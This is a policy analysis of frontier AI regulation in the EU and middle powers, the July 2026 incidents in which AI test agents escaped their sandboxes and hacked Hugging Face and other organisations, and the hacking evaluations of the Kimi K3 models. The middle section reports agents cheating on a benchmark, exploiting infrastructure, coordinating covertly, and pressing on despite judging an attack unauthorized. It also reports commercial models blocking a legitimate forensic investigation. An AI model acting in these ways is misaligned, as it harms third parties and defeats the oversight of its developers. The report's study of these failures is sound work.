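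The EU kept the rules that could slow a frontier developer down. Companies with the most advanced models must tell the Commission about them, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations for the first year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission has been able to investigate, order changes and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market.

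In the racing model, the delay barely changed *k*, the speed a developer loses for each unit of safety. Leaders who wanted to speed up frontier development delayed the wrong rules. By "the AI race", they may well have meant something else, such as how quickly European companies adopt AI. The high-risk rules do affect adoption, but adoption doesn't have to be a race, since a hospital in Lyon doesn't need to buy diagnostic software before a hospital in Shanghai does.

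The rules on models are softer in practice than on paper. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will show how willing it is to use those powers. The detailed instructions for developers are in a code of practice, which most relevant companies have signed. Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only its signatories. The Omnibus's one notable concession on general-purpose models was to remove the Commission's power to extend the code to everyone.

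### How the EU compares with other middle powers

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others use and regulate AI. They counted the EU as one of the 20, so readers can use the findings to check whether it is typical. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's official laws, guidance and strategies using the same list of terms. They recorded what each relevant provision required, whom it applied to and its legal force. They also recorded when a full search on a topic found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

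The researchers found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, and 205 confirmed gaps. They sorted the provisions into four areas by stage, from before a model's release to after harm has occurred.

| Area | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Looking for large-scale dangers | Only four jurisdictions have any binding provisions |
| Evaluation and verification | Testing models and checking claims about them | 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
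| Prohibitions and monitoring | Banning uses, abilities or results, and noticing breaches | 90 of 127 prohibitions concern uses and 24 concern abilities |
| Serious incident reporting | Telling an authority about serious harm | Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions on these subjects, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while half of the jurisdictions have none. Even where rules are binding, they may not apply to developers. No jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to report serious incidents with their general-purpose models. The paper's abstract lists the EU as the only jurisdiction that requires developers to test their models, but its detailed findings also list South Korea.

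The focus on uses matters for safety because a government can test for a dangerous ability before release, but it can usually punish misuse only afterwards. The researchers found only one prohibition on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking abilities. Their data excludes defence and national security, so some governments may have stricter rules than it shows.

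Even after the delay, the EU puts stronger duties on frontier developers than any other jurisdiction in the study. Part of its lead comes from the study's method, since the researchers acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act. But the method doesn't explain the difference in enforcement. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body to evaluate AI, and only one of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, has the power to act on its findings.

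### Britain, Japan and India

Britain has gone furthest in building the capacity to test models without requiring developers to take part. Its AI Security Institute measures what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and how much more a person can do with a model than without it (known as uplift). But companies choose which models to submit, and the institute has no legal mandate. Schwab and colleagues found 44 relevant British provisions, of which 12 are binding. Those 12 are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models. A company in a close race could therefore shorten or skip a test without breaking any law.

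None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding, but its rules may be stronger than they look. A 2026 government guideline sets testing requirements for generative AI that public bodies buy. Officials use check sheets to verify a system before it goes into service and after any major update to the model. Suppliers have a clear reason to comply because they want the contract. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". This approach can work well for companies that sell to the Japanese state or worry about displeasing it, but it gives Japan much less influence over an American developer's decision to release a model worldwide.

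India relies mainly on regulators it already had. Its computer emergency team expects reports of certain cyber incidents within six hours, and these now include attacks that use AI. India's one binding instrument, from February 2026, applies to online platforms and not to developers. Platforms that fail to act can lose their legal protection from liability for what users post. India has also proposed a national database of AI incidents in which reporting would carry no threat of a penalty. That could bring in more reports, since companies would have less reason to hide a failure, but it would leave the government with little power over companies that don't report.

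All three governments can learn something about frontier models, but none can make a developer fix one. They may still benefit from the EU's rules. If a developer makes its model safer to satisfy the AI Office, users in Delhi may get the safer version too. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about how often this will happen. Many of the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. But a company can easily give European customers fuller documentation than it gives others. Switzerland has only one relevant document of its own, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

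### Whether governments that fund national models regulate less

A government that pays for a national model has a motive to regulate it lightly. Strict rules could slow the project down, and a fine would fall partly on the state's own investment. If this motive determined policy, the countries with national models should have the weakest rules.

Governments that back national AI models regulate AI in different ways. South Korea has the most ambitious of the national model programmes described so far, and it is the only jurisdiction in the study apart from the EU whose own law imposes binding duties on developers. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's, so a model between the two thresholds would face the strictest duties only in the EU. Switzerland paid for Apertus and has no binding rules on general-purpose AI. Singapore, which funds a regional language model, publishes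 detailed testing methods and lets companies decide whether to use them. Taiwan, which also has a national model, has binding laws against particular uses of AI but nothing on evaluating models.

Schwab and colleagues noticed that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted the most demanding bills outside the EU, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. One possible reason is that a country without its own developers has less to lose from strict rules. But none of the four bills has passed. Brazil's legislature has had its bill for over three years, and Chile's new government has not supported the Chilean bill. A government can easily look ambitious by drafting a strict bill, but it is harder to stay ambitious once companies start to lobby against it. The researchers say their data cannot show whether a bigger industry leads to weaker rules.

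The study also can't show that funding a model changes a government's behaviour in either direction. It doesn't record how much each government spends on models, and the researchers chose the 20 jurisdictions for their variety and for the languages they could read. Legal tradition may explain much of the difference between Japan and Brazil, for example. The number of provisions is also a poor measure of their effect. South Korea's binding duties carry only a token fine, while a company can lose a contract for not following Japan's non-binding guideline.

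Changes within one country would be better evidence, because its legal tradition and trading partners stay much the same. South Korea may provide such evidence once its grace period ends and the government has to decide how strictly to treat its own frontier developer.

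## The July 2026 OpenAI intrusion and how AI failures cross borders

In July 2026, shortly before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's computers. Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents. A country that had banned all four companies' products would have been just as exposed, because the models reached their targets over the internet during tests.

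### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Developers run such tests with most safeguards off, since filters would hide what a model can do. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and use a weakness in software. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, copies of a model that carry out long jobs by themselves. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal service.

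On 8 July agents used flaws in that service to reach the internet and began looking for answers to the test. One place they looked was Hugging Face, a French-American company that hosts AI models and datasets from around the world. Between 11 and 13 July they broke in using login credentials that some of its users had exposed online, combined with weaknesses in the company's own systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control over part of the infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

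OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised inside its network.

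The intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating, but some had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had no acceptable way to give up on a task they could not do.

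### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The company shut the attackers out, reported the matter to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security staff received an alert about strange activity in their own network on 19 July. They connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told that company the same day. They told the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

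OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to prevent the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same hacking test, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the internal software service offline. OpenAI repaired the service, resumed testing on 7 July and lost control of the agents again the next day. It had a system for monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

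### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had broken into three organisations since April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that supplied the test environments, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic found all three cases within two days and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

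Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Irregular had made the same configuration error, but it denied that the case was a "sandbox escape", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google knew of three similar cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Google's explanation was that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as a real company.

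### "Rogue" models or human failure

Several experts objected to the many news reports that said OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices". Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions and that OpenAI failed to enforce any limits.

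The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) defends the word "rogue" because no human knew of the attack or approved it. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI may be approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

The critics are right that OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion, since its own timeline shows that it ignored or misunderstood signals for seven weeks. But the claim that the models only followed instructions doesn't fit the logs that OpenAI published later. The task was to attack a test program, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before it carried on. Other agents with similar tasks saw what was happening on the message board and refused to join in. OpenAI also found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for probing the systems around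 them, which may have made the research model more likely to do so in the test.

Anthropic's cases look more like human error, because an open connection and a false statement about internet access would mislead almost any system. But in all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

A third group dismissed the story as marketing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* responds that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days and that law enforcement became involved. The disclosure also delayed OpenAI's own work. The company paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

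Better engineering would have stopped these incidents, but engineers now have to design a sandbox assuming the model inside may attack it. OpenAI could shut its agents down because the model ran on OpenAI's machines, but nobody could shut down every copy of a model with published parameters.

This kind of failure is likely to cross borders because AI systems are opaque, AI is used to improve AI, and the same models and cloud services are embedded in many countries.

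### Opacity

A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program. Testers have to run the model and watch what it does, and their findings may not hold under other conditions. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A tester who had seen only the public product could therefore have missed the danger almost completely.

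Even a developer with full access can miss a problem. OpenAI learned only afterwards that forbidden communication between agents had become more common during training. Reading a model's written reasoning helps catch such problems, as OpenAI's retrospective tests showed, but someone has to read it in time and know what to look for.

Foreign regulators know less. In spring 2026 Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

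Outside investigators can also be limited to examining only part of an incident. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days, as its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. OpenAI asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and the slow response afterwards.

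### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If this makes progress much faster, models may gain dangerous abilities before anyone has designed tests for those abilities.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year and would roughly triple in the six months a regulator might take to prepare a test.

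*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

Neither set of figures shows AI improving itself without human help. METR's horizon comes mostly from software tasks that people designed and can check, but research also involves choosing what to try and interpreting unclear results. At OpenAI, people gave the agents their tasks, and the agents failed at more than half of those lasting two to four hours. Faster work on single tasks may also speed up a whole project less than it seems. If AI did half of the work on a new model instantly and the other half took as long as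 before, the project would be only twice as fast. But success at these tasks doubled in seven months, so people are doing a shrinking share of the work.

The July intrusion shows how precautions can fall behind. OpenAI had designed its sandbox around the threats it knew about, but the agents found flaws unknown to both OpenAI and the software's maker. Faster AI can also help defenders. Hugging Face's AI tools reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and OpenAI plans to have its models test its defences continuously. How well testing keeps up will depend partly on how much of the extra speed companies use for testing.

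### One fault in many countries

Companies in dozens of countries run on the same few models, cloud services and software libraries, so one fault can appear in all of those countries at once. For example, an outage at Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, can disrupt sites in many countries.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* traces the failure to a routine change to database permissions. The change caused the database to write duplicate entries into a file used by a machine-learning system that separates human visitors from bots. The duplicates doubled the file's size. Cloudflare generates a new version of the file every five minutes and sends it to all the machines in its network, where the oversized file broke the software that directs traffic.

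Cloudflare's services began failing at 11:20 UTC, and its engineers first suspected an attack. People around the world lost access to services including ChatGPT and X. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06. No government outside the United States could have fixed the fault, and a European company with a European AI model would still have gone offline if its website depended on Cloudflare.

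AI developers distribute updates in much the same way. When a company replaces the model behind its service, customers in every country may get the new version within hours, along with any fault that testers missed.

Shared software can also carry an attack to people the attacker didn't target. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company unconnected to the test, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Testing firms can spread faults too. Irregular spread an error that affected both Anthropic and Meta.

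### Why a national model gives little protection

The model could attack organisations whether or not they used it. A country that runs its schools, hospitals and ministries on its own model can still have them hacked by a foreign one. It may also depend on shared infrastructure. Switzerland's Apertus, for example, can be downloaded from Hugging Face. If the agents had altered the public models there, a Swiss hospital could have downloaded a tampered copy of Apertus.

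A model that a country can run itself helps after an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside its network. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready in advance, and a country does not need its own frontier laboratory to do so.

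A new laboratory would add another place where containment can fail. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of a serious containment failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A sixth, equally careful laboratory would raise it to 47%, while a hurried one with a 30% chance of failure would raise it to 59%. These percentages are invented, and real failures are not fully independent because laboratories share suppliers such as Irregular. Other countries would bear part of the extra risk without any say in how carefully the new laboratory worked.

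National programmes have strong reasons to hurry. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls unless their rivals do too, according to NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. After the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) introduced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI could absorb the delay because it is one of the leaders, but a team in South Korea's contest that stopped training for a month could be eliminated at the next deadline.

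Today's national models are mostly much less capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, so an equally sophisticated escape is unlikely. But in Anthropic's incidents, its models got in through basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and a less capable model could do the same if someone left a connection open. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. A government could build that skill before it decides whether to fund a laboratory.

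### Which incidents developers must report

Governments can respond to an incident abroad only if they hear about it. The table shows the main reporting duties of frontier developers under US state law and EU law. The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, with a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
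| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |

Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could reveal weak containment before it causes an incident, which a reporting duty cannot do.

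California's law may not cover what happened at OpenAI. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, but only if this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking but not an escape, so lawyers could argue either way.

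The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that it would require reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Its drafters seem to have assumed that tests would not affect anything outside the test environment.

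These AI laws do not require a developer whose model attacks an organisation to notify that organisation or its government. An Indian or Brazilian ministry would have to learn of an incident from the company, the press or another regulator. Google's two months of silence show how long that can take. Incident alerts shared between governments would fill part of this gap.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

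### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to investigate them. It was also adding 38 people to the AI Office and had opened a whistleblower channel, according to Fortune (2026).

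Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. According to EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

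Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models hit any organisations in the EU, and says only that it is assessing their replies.

The main legal obstacle is an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption prevents the Commission from acting on either incident, because both happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

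The exemption plausibly covers OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release. It is harder to apply to Claude Opus 4.7, because Anthropic had already released that model and had a duty to assess and reduce its risks. The Act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but its drafters were thinking of planned trials, and a court might not extend those words to an accidental escape.

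The exemption makes sense because researchers need to study dangerous abilities before release, which would be very hard if every experiment had to meet the rules for a finished product. But developers remove safeguards for these tests, so a broad reading of the exemption would leave a model least regulated when it is most dangerous. If the companies win this argument, the EU could penalise them for poorly documenting a model on sale, but would have to rely on older laws if an unreleased model broke into a European hospital's systems.

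## Kimi K3 and reliance on Chinese open-weight models

On 27 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost much less per task. The following month, the best model in South Korea's national contest trailed the leading American models by at least 14 points. A country that wanted a strong model under its own control could now download a better one than most national programmes could expect to build.

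### What a country controls when it runs a published model

A government that runs K3 on its own computers decides who may use it and for what. Prompts and answers stay on its machines, so neither Moonshot nor an American cloud company sees them. It can train the model further on local law or a minority language. The model also keeps working whatever happens abroad because, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, a developer can't change or retire a copy that someone else holds. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

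K3 is free to download, but running it requires expensive computers. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). One of Nvidia's B200 chips holds about 180 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least nine. These chips usually come in servers of eight, which makes two servers the practical minimum. At the rental price the South Korean government gave for its contest, 16 chips would cost about $1 million a year. Two servers might be enough for a ministry, but a whole country would need far more. K3 is still cheaper to run than its size suggests. It divides most of its parameters into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

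The government had no say in how Moonshot trained K3, has no right to a successor, and inherits any faults Moonshot missed or left in. The licence may also impose conditions. Moonshot's earlier K2 licence only required very large commercial services to display the model's name, but the K3 licence requires some American companies that sell access to the model to have a contract with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that those contracts would become illegal if Washington put Moonshot on a sanctions list. A country that rents K3 from an American cloud company could then lose it as suddenly as it lost Fable in June, while a country running K3 on its own servers could keep using it.

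### What British and American testers found

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July, eleven days before it published the weights. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how well K3 could hack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each one into a working attack and gets credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

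The table compares K3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, also a Chinese model and previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The American models' average score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
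| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was well behind the best closed models, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. They did not show that it could do the same to a well-defended one. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the goal.

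The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to what the models can do. For an attacker, though, K3 was probably closer to its American competitors than the scores suggest, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

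The results were also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few tests, and K3's overall rating for hacking is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings.

AISI had just published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that it couldn't tell from these figures whether open-weight models would also match the much bigger jump that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

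### The improved version and Mythos

An open-weight model made that jump within months. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot had tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. It removed hacking data before the release, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), and Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had reduced the model's offensive abilities. Yet AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found the two models about equal on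 three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show that either model is better. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could break into the hardest network, though two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models had. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to alter or trick it. As before, nobody was defending the networks.

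Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Moonshot's precautions achieved, because they have no version of K3.1 Pro without the precautions to compare it with. Much of hacking consists of reading code and keeping a long task on track, and Moonshot was training the model to do both better. A developer will struggle to remove a model's ability to hack while improving those same skills for all other uses.

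About five months after the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, anyone with enough hardware could run a comparable model. The restriction could therefore have delayed foreign attackers by a few months at most. It also left foreign defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 with less time to use it to find their own weaknesses before attackers got similar help.

In early December, K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). K3 had been only three points behind Fable in July, so the gap appears to have grown even though the Chinese model improved. A country that relies on open-weight models therefore gets a recent model, but not the latest.

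### How an open release affects race pressure

A recent model is enough for many purposes, so a country that can download one has less reason to train its own. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that if open models stay competitive, many countries will have less at stake in frontier competition. It also says that governments often haven't worked out which of their needs a "good enough" model could meet.

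In the racing model, lower stakes reduce the risk of disaster. A country has an enmity of 1 if an American cut-off would leave it with nothing. If a free model that is a few months old would still give it 60% of the value of the American one, its enmity is 0.4. If that country is 0.1 behind the leader, this lower enmity raises the safety level the leader can maintain from 0.1 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster falls from 90% to 75%.

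But the same download helps followers catch up. If it cuts the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.05, the leader's safety falls back to 0.125, erasing most of the benefit. K3.1 Pro shows how far a developer can get in three months by starting from K3. Another company or government with enough chips could do the same without paying for the original training. A cheap competitor also puts commercial pressure on American developers to release their next models sooner.

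Open releases therefore probably reduce race pressure on countries that were never going to reach the frontier, and increase it on developers who are close to it. A country far from the frontier benefits only if it is willing to use someone else's model. South Korea's contest, for example, would have disqualified a team that built on K3.

### Why nobody can recall K3

Anthropic could switch Fable off and bring it back with a better filter, but Moonshot can't do either for copies of K3 that other people have downloaded. According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's parameters permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Anyone with a copy can also change how the model behaves, including by removing its safeguards.

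Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The joint assessment of K3 came out four days before Moonshot published the parameters, so the company could in principle have reacted to it. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro about a month after the parameters were available, so the results could only serve as a warning.

Even an early test can't show how capable an open-weight model will become. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates these models because its staff didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them, but further training can improve them by much more than that. In July, K3 was far behind the best closed models at hacking, and an improved version matched Mythos 5 before the end of the year. A regulator who approves an open-weight model based on such tests is also approving everything others later build from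 it.

The benefits and risks of K3 go to different people. A ministry that runs it gains a model nobody can take away, but a hospital in another country that has never used a Chinese model may face more attacks because criminals can get the same files. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford found that debates about AI sovereignty rarely deal with such dangers, since many governments worry more about dependence. Governments might pay more attention to these dangers if their own infrastructure were attacked.

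Defenders can download K3 too, and Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse the July intrusion. But a hospital has to find and repair every serious weakness, often in old equipment, because an attacker needs only one. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives hospitals some time to prepare. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027.

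### Whether China will keep publishing its models

Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, the Chinese government can't disable a copy already running in a Swiss or Brazilian data centre, but it can stop the release of the next model. The US government, by contrast, can cut off an American online service that a hospital is already using.

In early July, Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, including open ones. The commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about the limits, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). Potkin's anonymous sources said the limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Chinese legal experts had proposed a graded system at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic open tools would only have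 to file a notice, more advanced tools would face a security review, and the state would keep the most sensitive models private or inside China.

Ten days after Potkin's report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as a promise. In the same speech Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two aims. The government could easily stop a company from publishing a model but let Moonshot publish K3, so it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

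China has good reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. The releases bring its companies attention, investors and skilled staff, and may win customers for Chinese cloud services. They also let other people supply the hardware, which helps developers who are short of chips and can't easily serve millions of users while training their next model. And they undercut the high prices that American companies rely on.

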